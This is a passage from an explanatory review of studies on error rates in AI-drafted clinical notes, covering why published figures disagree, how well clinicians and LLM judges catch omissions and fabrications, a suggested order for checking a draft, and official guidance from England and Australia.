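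4. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 cases in which they disagreed.

This panel of models upheld 618 findings across 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Two findings can describe the same mistake, and the team's main estimate is about 265 distinct errors. A second grouping method gave between 352 and 529. The choice of method does not change the share of notes with an error.

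Excluding invented identities lowers the share of affected notes to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the patient's record might have a different error rate. The record could prevent other errors, such as a missing allergy, but an outdated medication list could introduce new ones.

The share of notes with a finding was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because Scribe A worked from transcripts and so could not mishear anything. The share also varied by source, from 43.4% for notes on the PriMock57 consultations to 18.3% for 30 consultations in which the team had planted traps and 13.5% for ten written by a co-author who did not know about the traps. The team's own material therefore lowered the overall figure.

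Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which items the panel had upheld. Sebastian Fox, the lead author and a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, but also considered all nine rejected items in his sample to be real errors. Hannah Warren-Miell, a clinician with no other role in the study, agreed with all 12 upheld findings in her sample and also thought all four rejected items were real.

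Together, the two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. Perhaps nearly everything Claude Opus 5 listed as important was a real error, or perhaps clinicians tend to accept a reported error when asked to check it. The samples contained no deliberately false reports, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The authors work for Composo, which develops tools for evaluating AI. They didn't test a product of their own, but their employer benefits if hospitals conclude that AI scribes need more evaluation. They published the prompts, the software and every finding with its evidence from the transcript, but not the product names or the notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the figures for each scribe.

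### Results from other studies

In most other studies, omissions are the most common type of error. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) tested two commercial scribes using scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read the scripts aloud to the scribes. The residents then found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

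The two products had nearly the same number of errors (66 and 61) and differed mainly in the type of error. The product with fewer omissions had more irrelevant or misplaced text (15 instances compared with four), possibly because it included more of the conversation. A senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, which probably made drafting notes easier than it would be for a real visit.

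Anderson and colleagues used a stricter method. They tested four commercial scribes and one free one on recordings of 14 simulated visits, then compared each draft with a list of the visit's key facts. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing, wrong or only partly right. The rate was 46.1% for the free product and ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% for the commercial ones. Omissions accounted for 76.3% of errors. Yet the drafts averaged 36 out of 45 on PDQI-9, a score that would usually suggest good notes.

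Only 35.8% of the key facts were correct in all five drafts of a visit, and only 4.3% were wrong or missing in all five. When one product misses a fact or gets it wrong, another usually gets it right. This suggests that most of the errors are avoidable, but also that experience with one scribe does little to predict another's mistakes.

Anderson and colleagues also traced errors from the transcript to the note. The four commercial products' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of these did, or roughly three per draft. The drafts contained far more errors than that, so most errors in the drafts probably arose when the model wrote the note, although many of the medication errors seemed to start with a misheard word.

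Taylor and colleagues studied real visits. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe rated 356 drafts of their own visits in July and August 2024:

| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts in which it was rated 4 or 5 for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Fabrication | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something from the visit recorded wrongly or credited to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
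| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The severity scale rated the risk an error would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem. The physicians usually rated a draft within a few hours of the visit and had no fixed list of facts to compare it with, so they probably missed some errors, especially omissions of things they had also forgotten.

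In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues counted errors by sentence. They all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from PriMock57 transcripts, and recruited 50 doctors to look for errors. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the note.

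These averages don't describe any particular product, because the experiments varied widely. In one, the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes in this experiment contained 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. Corti also found a rise in unsupported statements with its own fact-extraction method. In another experiment, detailed style instructions, including one to always state whether the patient has drug allergies, helped reduce major omissions from 24 to 10 in 25 notes.

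### From sentences to notes

An error rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If a share *p* of sentences contains a fabrication, and each sentence is independent of the others, the chance that a note with *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a note of 20 sentences, this gives 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the figure to 35%.

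Errors may not be independent, however. A bad recording or a confusing conversation can cause several errors in one note, so the same number of errors affects fewer notes. The drafts in Biro and colleagues' study averaged 2.9 errors each. If the errors had been scattered at random, about 94% of drafts would have had at least one, but only 70% did. The 26% estimate for a 20-sentence note is therefore probably too high. If fabrications always came in groups of three, for example, the 191 in Asgari and colleagues' study would have affected only about 64 of the 450 notes, or 14%.

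The omission rate is even more misleading, because it is a percentage of all sentences in the transcript, including greetings and small talk. The average consultation had 110 sentences, so a rate of 3.45% means 3.8 omitted sentences per note. Most were minor, but Asgari and colleagues found about two major omissions for every three notes, meaning omissions that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

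### Why the figures disagree

The headline results use different units, and different people or models looked for the errors:

| Study | Result | Who looked for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | At least one error in 70% of drafts | Residents who had just read the script aloud |
| Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong | Experts with a list of facts |
| Taylor and colleagues | Omissions in 18% of drafts, fabrications in 11.5% | The physician who had seen the patient |
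| Fox and colleagues | At least one error in 31.3% of drafts | AI models with instructions to reject doubtful errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | Fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences, omission of 3.45% of transcript sentences | Two doctors per note, with the transcript |

Checking a draft against a long list of small facts will almost certainly turn up an error. Anderson and colleagues found about 16 errors per draft, while Biro and colleagues found about three. The scribes in the two studies may have performed similarly, since Anderson and colleagues' lists contained roughly 60 facts per visit and the residents in Biro and colleagues' study had no such list.

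A supplier could truthfully advertise different omission rates depending on how serious an omission must be to count. In Taylor and colleagues' study, 18% of drafts had an omission, but only 2% had one that the physician considered potentially serious.

Studies draw on different source material. Actors usually speak clearly and take turns, and scripts are cleaner still, while real visits include interruptions and relatives. Ha and colleagues found that irrelevant conversation and extra speakers affected the accuracy of the six scribes they tested. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith and colleagues, 2025) used written records instead. GPT-4 summarized 100 past emergency visits, and 42% of the summaries contained fabrications and 47% had omissions. These rates are much higher than those of Taylor and colleagues, but the task was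 different, and the reviewers were searching specifically for errors in each section.

Reviewers differ in what they notice and in what they consider an error. Fox and colleagues cite research by a scribe company in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians checked random notes of their own and reported that fabrications and omissions were infrequent, though they may have missed some.

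### The effect of one instruction

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewer's strictness. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of their notes again. This time, they told it to keep an item if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The model and the evidence stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
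|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient toward the possible error | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of possible errors that were upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and nearly every note then counted as having at least one error. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

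These figures can't be checked against a correct answer. But the two clinicians accepted all 13 of the rejected items they saw, so their standard was probably closer to the second instruction. In one of these items, the patient's rash faded when pressed. The doctor had mentioned a rash that doesn't fade, a warning sign of meningitis, and the draft recorded it as something the doctor had seen. The panel had rejected this as an error. Most doctors would surely want to correct it before signing, so 31.3% probably underestimates the share of notes that need a correction.

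The strict instruction also changed the mix of errors. Omissions made up 23.1% of Fox and colleagues' findings, compared with 54% to 83% in Biro and colleagues' study. The panel upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications but 6.1% of possible omissions. It is much harder to prove that a missing fact was important enough to include than to show that a statement has no basis in the transcript.

The panel also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. This was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections the team examined. For example, if a note mentioned hives from penicillin in a paragraph about the patient's childhood but left the allergy section blank, the panel could count the allergy as recorded. A pharmacist who looked only at the allergy section would miss it.

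### When an inference counts as a fabrication

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the documentation company Augnito, argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that strict reviewers count too many statements as fabrications. Their example is a patient who has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months without food. They consider peptic ulcer a reasonable inference to list in the draft as a likely diagnosis, even if the doctor never said the words.

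In a test on notes from 100 consultations, the average fabrication rate was 35.2% when an LLM judge accepted only explicit statements as support. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge could also accept reasonable inferences and look up medical terms in a reference database. Human reviewers put the rate at 10.4%.

The argument is convincing for synonyms, since nothing is invented when a draft lists metformin and the patient gave a brand name. But the argument is less convincing for diagnoses, because the note should record what the doctor concluded. If the doctor suspected a gallbladder problem, "likely peptic ulcer" is an error even if an ulcer is plausible.

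The more generous judge also accepted standard phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs were normal. That phrase describes the patient's appearance, and normal vital signs don't show that anyone assessed it. Under this rule, reviewers could accept some of the invented examination findings that worried Fox and colleagues. Reviewers should probably allow inferences about terminology but mark unspoken findings and diagnoses for the doctor to confirm.

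These disagreements help explain why published fabrication rates for AI summaries of medical text range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting such studies.

### Errors in notes written by people

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without one for the notes they replace, and few studies have measured both in the same way. Palm and colleagues did, and their reviewers reported fabrications more often in the AI drafts than in the physicians' notes. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, and their notes contained slightly more fabrications than the AI's but fewer omissions.

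Asgari and colleagues also claim that their best prompts produced fewer errors than people do. They cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. Their best results were one major fabrication and 10 major omissions in 25 notes with one prompt, and two major fabrications and no major omissions with another. But these figures leave out minor omissions. With those included, the two prompts produced about 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, which is still fewer than four, but by a much smaller margin.

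Even that comparison is doubtful. Different reviewers counted the errors in the two studies, and Fox and colleagues' experiment shows how much the count can depend on the reviewer. Asgari and colleagues also improved their prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same transcripts, so the final prompts might do worse on new consultations.

The two audits by Fox and colleagues are just as hard to compare. Their audit of clinician-written notes found important discrepancies in every PriMock57 note it covered, while their audit of AI scribes found errors in 43.4% of the notes on PriMock57 consultations. This difference doesn't show that the AI notes were better, because a single model audited the clinicians' notes, without a panel instructed to reject doubtful errors. Fox and colleagues say that their audit of scribes can't show whether AI notes contain more errors than the notes they replace.

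Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes made with dictation software. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) points out that doctors often copy text from earlier notes, so one wrong statement can appear in the record for years. A fresh AI draft could keep an old error from being repeated, but a new error in the draft could also spread if the doctor later copies from it.

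### What is known about harm

Most of the evidence on harm is expert opinion about what an error could do. Anderson and colleagues judged that the average draft had three errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. Across all the drafts, 13 errors could have caused severe harm or death. Nine of these involved omissions, and five concerned medication.

They considered one of the 13 potentially fatal. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor decided to admit the patient immediately and start 4.5 g of the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. It omitted the drug's name and dose. A nurse who relied on the note could have delayed treatment that the patient needed within hours.

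Omissions are more common than fabrications, but a fabrication seems more likely to be serious. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of fabrications as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians rated nine of 41 fabrications (22%) and seven of 64 omissions (11%) as 4 or 5 for severity. An invented instruction can lead someone to act on it, while a missing detail often makes no difference to the patient's care. But omissions are so much more frequent that they can still account for most of the serious errors, as they did in Anderson and colleagues' study.

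Kornblith and colleagues found many errors in GPT-4's summaries, but the average potential for harm was only 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and just three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse. Fox and colleagues, by contrast, classed 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Their method had already removed most of the unimportant errors, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all scribe errors are critical.

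In Taylor and colleagues' study of real visits, which gives the best sense of scale, physicians found a potentially serious error in 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%). If the same rate applied to all 7,545 drafts from the two-month pilot, about 400 would have contained one. The physicians could correct the 19 errors they found before they reached anyone. Taylor and colleagues could not count the errors that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to cause harm.

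None of these studies followed patients to see whether an error in a draft changed their treatment. In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) say research is only beginning to measure harm systematically. Studies of AI summaries of medical text also rarely analyze the risks to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only one did.

The total harm will also depend on how errors are distributed. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that AI errors may be more uniform than human ones and harder to see. A doctor who habitually forgets to record a diagnosis affects only their own patients. If a popular scribe's template drops diagnoses, as Scribe A's two formats sometimes did, the same gap could appear in thousands of clinics at once. However, the company could also fix it for all of them with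 one update.

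## Checking a draft before signing

An error in an AI draft does little harm if the clinician corrects it before signing. Nobody knows how reliably clinicians do this with notes, but the closest experiment, which used replies to patients' messages, gave discouraging results.

### Do clinicians catch errors?

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

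On average, the physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. These figures mean that 13 or 14 physicians missed the error in each draft, so none of the four was much easier to spot than the others. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Checking a message is only partly like checking a note. A doctor who checks a note has usually just spoken to the patient and can compare the draft with a fresh memory, which should make errors easier to catch. But a note is usually longer than a reply and contains more facts to check. Serious errors also seem to be rarer in notes. The simulation had errors in 22% of its drafts, while physicians at the University of California, Davis found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of theirs. Doctors may check less carefully when nearly every draft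 is fine. Because of these differences, the share of errors they miss in notes could be higher or lower than two-thirds.

More encouragingly, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review *For the record*. But those notes usually start from a doctor's own dictation, and a wrong word is easier to notice in a sentence you composed yourself. In the Seoul study of discharge notes, five of six emergency physicians removed an invented splint from the draft.

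Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

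The effect on notes may be smaller, because a doctor who has just chosen a dose knows what it was, while a radiologist looking at an ambiguous image has some reason to defer to a second opinion. But a doctor who has forgotten a detail may accept the draft's version just as readily. None of the studies in the review directly tested whether fluent AI-written text makes automation bias worse.

### What clinicians change

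Several studies report how much clinicians edit their drafts. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians in Hawaii assessed 494 of their own notes. They reported that 21.1% had needed no edits and that they had changed less than a quarter of the text in 83.6%. At Davis, Taylor and colleagues used software data on 960 notes and found that physicians left 14.9% unedited. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

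A low edit rate can mean that the drafts were good or that nobody checked them properly. About two-thirds of the drafts the Davis physicians rated had no reported problem, so all the unedited drafts could have been fine. But if the 143 unedited drafts had contained serious errors at the same 5.3% rate as the rated ones, about eight errors would have gone into the record. The real number was probably lower, because physicians who spotted a serious error would have edited the draft.

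A doctor can rewrite half the sentences in a draft for style and still overlook a wrong dose, so a high edit rate doesn't prove careful checking either. Edit rates are more useful for spotting changes. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes over time, because a shift in either could mean physicians have become less vigilant. A clinic could then compare a sample of unedited notes with their recordings.

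Clinicians often add more to a draft than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 notes, three-quarters of them by trainees. They added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The median was 50 words added per note and none deleted. This fits the finding that omissions are the most common error in most studies, although some of the added text was probably information nobody had said aloud.

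Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. An edit could fall into more than one category. These are some of them, with an example of each:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
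| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "due to" became "likely due to" |

An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day. The table covers only what clinicians noticed and changed, so it leaves out any errors they overlooked. The sample also left out notes that no one had edited.

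The Dutch GPs in *Ambient scribe in general practice* said they edited nearly every summary. Almost all had to type the physical examination themselves because the scribe did not summarize it correctly. Several said essential information or risk factors were sometimes missing, and one kept making his own notes because he couldn't rely on the system.

Even after the GPs' edits, notes from the period with the scribe recorded 20% fewer symptoms than earlier notes (95% interval 8% to 31% fewer), while the Plan section was 57% longer. The study doesn't show whether the GPs were happy to lose some minor symptoms or overlooked important ones.

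### Why a missing fact is hard to see

A doctor checking a draft can miss an omission more easily than a false statement, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The doctor will notice that a penicillin allergy is missing from a diabetes note only if they remember the allergy or habitually check for allergies.

Doctors don't necessarily miss more omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in the message simulation caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. This is weak evidence because the simulation had only four faulty drafts. Omissions may also be easier to spot in a reply than in a note, because the patient's question suggests what the reply should contain and a note has no such prompt.

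### Can a second model find the errors?

An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and reports problems. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes to test such judges. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs the team removed a fact from one note, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.

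The team tried eight versions of a judge. The versions differed in whether they looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing facts, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they gave one answer or combined eight. The team measured how often each version scored the faulty note below the matching correct note, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

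| Type of error | Score across the eight versions |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Omission | 0.50 to 0.63 |

A clinic has no correct version of each note to compare it with, so its judge would have to assess the note alone. The version of the judge with the best omission score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, a difference too small to be useful. Another version flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of correct notes.

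Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a false statement gives the model something specific to look up in the transcript, while "Is anything missing?" does not. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. They tested two ways of doing this:

- In the multi-step method, a model lists facts without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation. A further step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, and a model then looks for each remaining fact in the note. This method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Each warning names the missing fact.
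- In the single-prompt method, one model does all the listing and checking in a single answer. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct ones, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

Even the single-prompt method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts and 180 have an omission, the rate physicians reported at Davis. At the benchmark's rates, this method would flag about 66 of those 180 and wrongly flag about 51 of the other 820. Of the drafts with no warning, 13% would still have an omission, compared with 18% of all drafts. A doctor would therefore be mistaken to skip the check just because a draft had no warning.

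Both methods also did badly when a fact was missing from its usual place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The length and quality of the list of facts matter too. A cruder method that checked about 62 facts per consultation, without weeding out unimportant ones, flagged 98.7% of correct notes.

Language models could do better than these results suggest, because the eight basic judges had to answer without first reasoning step by step. One of the eight, run with a model from Google's Gemini family, caught about 20% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of correct ones. Better models will probably catch more, but a clinic would need to test any judge on its own scribe's notes, because Fox and colleagues found that thresholds set on the benchmark did not carry over to real products' notes.

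High scores for added or altered content don't guarantee reliable warnings either. On 300 other clinical texts labelled by physicians, the judge with the best omission score found 51.3% of the errors while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct texts. It had no transcript to check these texts against, so the task was harder in that respect.

### An order for checking

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for checking AI-drafted notes. Only the first step below has experimental support, from tests on software rather than doctors. The other steps are inferences from errors that researchers and clinicians have found in drafts.

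1. *Recall the main facts before reading the draft.* These include why the patient came, what the examination showed, what the doctor decided and what should happen next. A fluent draft can make an incomplete account feel complete, and a short list made beforehand gives the doctor something to look for. In Fox and colleagues' tests, listing the facts first helped models find omissions.
2. *Check allergies and medicines.* Missing or wrong information about these was the largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes. The doctor should compare the draft with both the conversation and the chart, since either may be out of date.
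3. *Check every dose.* The number, unit and frequency can each be wrong while the sentence still looks normal.
4. *Check what the patient denied.* Drafts can turn a reported symptom into a denial, or leave out a denial that matters.
5. *Check the examination findings.* The doctor should delete any finding that nobody made and add those that nobody said aloud.
6. *Separate what has happened from what is planned.* If a note records a planned test as done, nobody may arrange it. Tests and orders were also the most common subject of the edits at Irvine.
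7. *Make sure each decision is the final one.* A draft can include a treatment that the doctor suggested and then dropped.
8. *Check the diagnosis and how certain it is.* Some drafts leave out the diagnosis, and others present a suspicion as a fact.
9. *Check the safety advice and follow-up.* The note should say which warning signs the doctor told the patient to watch for and when to come back. One draft at Davis left out a discussion of home safety and a recommendation for assisted living.

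The order puts likely harm ahead of frequency. Tests and orders would come before medicines if the order depended on frequency alone. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) also recommends checking medications and diagnoses first, but this is advice from an analyst who writes for a medical billing company rather than a finding.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine who used an AI scribe. Several of the steps match what the clinicians described. One said most edits to the patient's history added denials the AI had missed. Another said a diagnosis described as possible came out "as if it's definitive". Drafts could also keep an earlier version of the patient's story unless someone clearly restated the correction.

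If other people were in the room, the doctor should also check whose information is in the note. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Another draft included a discussion of chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which the scribe had recorded when a nurse came in to ask about them.

Some of the Irvine clinicians summarized the visit aloud before it ended. This covers the first step and may also prevent errors, because the recording then contains a clear final version of the plan and the patient can correct it. Nobody has measured how many errors this prevents. Guo and colleagues warn that doctors who use more medical jargon to help the scribe may confuse the patient.

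### Checking the faulty diabetes draft

The faulty AI draft of the invented diabetes visit was easy to read but had three dangerous errors. This is how the procedure would work if the doctor remembered the visit well:

| Step | What the doctor notices | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The main facts include a penicillin allergy, a smaller metformin increase and an HbA1c test to book | None yet |
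| Allergies and medicines | The draft has no allergy | Add "Allergy: penicillin (hives)" and update the chart |
| Doses | The Plan has metformin 1,000 mg twice daily | Change to 500 mg in the morning and 1,000 mg with the evening meal |
| Denials | No numbness or tingling in the feet, which is right | None |
| Examination | "Feet examined" gives no findings | Add "skin intact, pulses present" |
| Done or planned | "HbA1c done today" is false | Change to "Patient to book HbA1c" |
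| Final decisions | The 1,000 mg twice daily was the abandoned plan | Already corrected |
| Diagnosis | Type 2 diabetes with high glucose, which is right | None |
| Safety advice | The draft has none, and the doctor gave none | None |

The procedure gives the doctor two chances to catch each error, the wrong dose and the missing allergy. A doctor who had forgotten the allergy could still easily miss it, because the chart lists no allergies either. To catch it, the doctor would have to ask the patient or go back to the transcript.

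In the last row, the draft contains no safety advice. A doctor who added a standard sentence would be recording advice that the patient never received. If the patient needs advice, the doctor should contact them and record that conversation.

Correcting the three dangerous errors means changing about 15 words. In a 400-word note, that is less than 4% of the text, well below the median of 9% at Davis. A clinic that looked only at the percentage of words changed could easily conclude that a doctor who caught all three errors had checked the draft carelessly.

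### Official guidance in England and Australia

The clinician who uses a scribe is responsible for the accuracy of what goes into the record, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Clinicians must check the output every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any errors before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. NHS England also considers it good practice to state that a scribe helped write the text.

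Clinicians in England don't need explicit consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient about it at the start and respect a refusal. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator and the National Data Guardian contributed to NHS England's guidance.

A separate document, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, covers the organization's duties. These are the ones most relevant to checking:

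- appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of possible hazards, such as missing information
- train staff and make sure they approve every output before anyone acts on it
- audit notes regularly and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer
- connect the scribe to the record system, so that nobody has to copy notes across by hand

NHS England allows organizations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless the organization needs them to monitor the scribe's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence for an audit. An organization that wants to know how many errors its clinicians miss should therefore plan in advance to keep a sample of recordings for a limited time.

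In Australia, the clinician is also responsible for the note. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns clinicians about automation bias and tells them to review each summary, ideally at the end of the visit. They should check for bias, fabrications, missing information and "over-summarisation". They should label records that AI helped to create and report any harm or near misses.

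Neither NHS England's advice to staff nor the Australian scenario specifies an order for checking the draft or a minimum time to spend on it. Guo and colleagues recommend that institutions provide a standard checklist of what to verify.

The two countries differ on regulation. NHS England expects that a scribe using generative AI to write summaries would probably count as a medical device. The Australian commission says that scribes used for administrative tasks generally don't, but one that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned might. In both countries, much of the safety of the signed note depends on the clinician. According to an Australian government document quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*, quality assurance "relies on clinicians reviewing scribe outputs for accuracy". If clinicians miss close to two-thirds of errors, as physicians did in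 the message simulation, their review is a weak safeguard on its own.

### The cost of careful checking

Critics object that checking a draft properly takes as much time as the AI scribe saves. According to Healthed's *Four in 10 doctors use AI scribes, and some advocates are worried*, verifying every note meticulously would probably eliminate the productivity gains, but less careful checking lets unreliable information into the record.

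The figures give this objection some support. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In the emergency department study, the team estimated that reading all 248 drafts once at an average speed would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per draft, without verifying or correcting anything. The better of the two scribes in the UCLA trial saved about 23 seconds per note, so an extra half-minute of checking per note would have more than cancelled the saving.

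The UCLA doctors were presumably already checking their drafts to some extent, so the 23 seconds already account for that time. A doctor who already checks doses and allergies would need less extra time for the procedure above than one who only skims.

Bala argues that clinics should set aside some of the saved time for review instead of filling it with more appointments. That is sensible only if scribes save enough time. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analyzed 162 Reddit discussions from clinician forums. Contributors linked problems with scribes to time pressure, rigid templates and poor connections with the record system, as well as to individual checking habits. Reddit users may not be typical clinicians, and the team could not verify their accounts, but their posts suggest that telling doctors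 to be careful won't be enough if their schedules leave no time to check.

A doctor with limited time can also check some drafts more closely than others. The Dutch GPs found that summaries tended to be worse for follow-up visits, phone calls, consultations involving several people or complaints, and patients who switched between languages.
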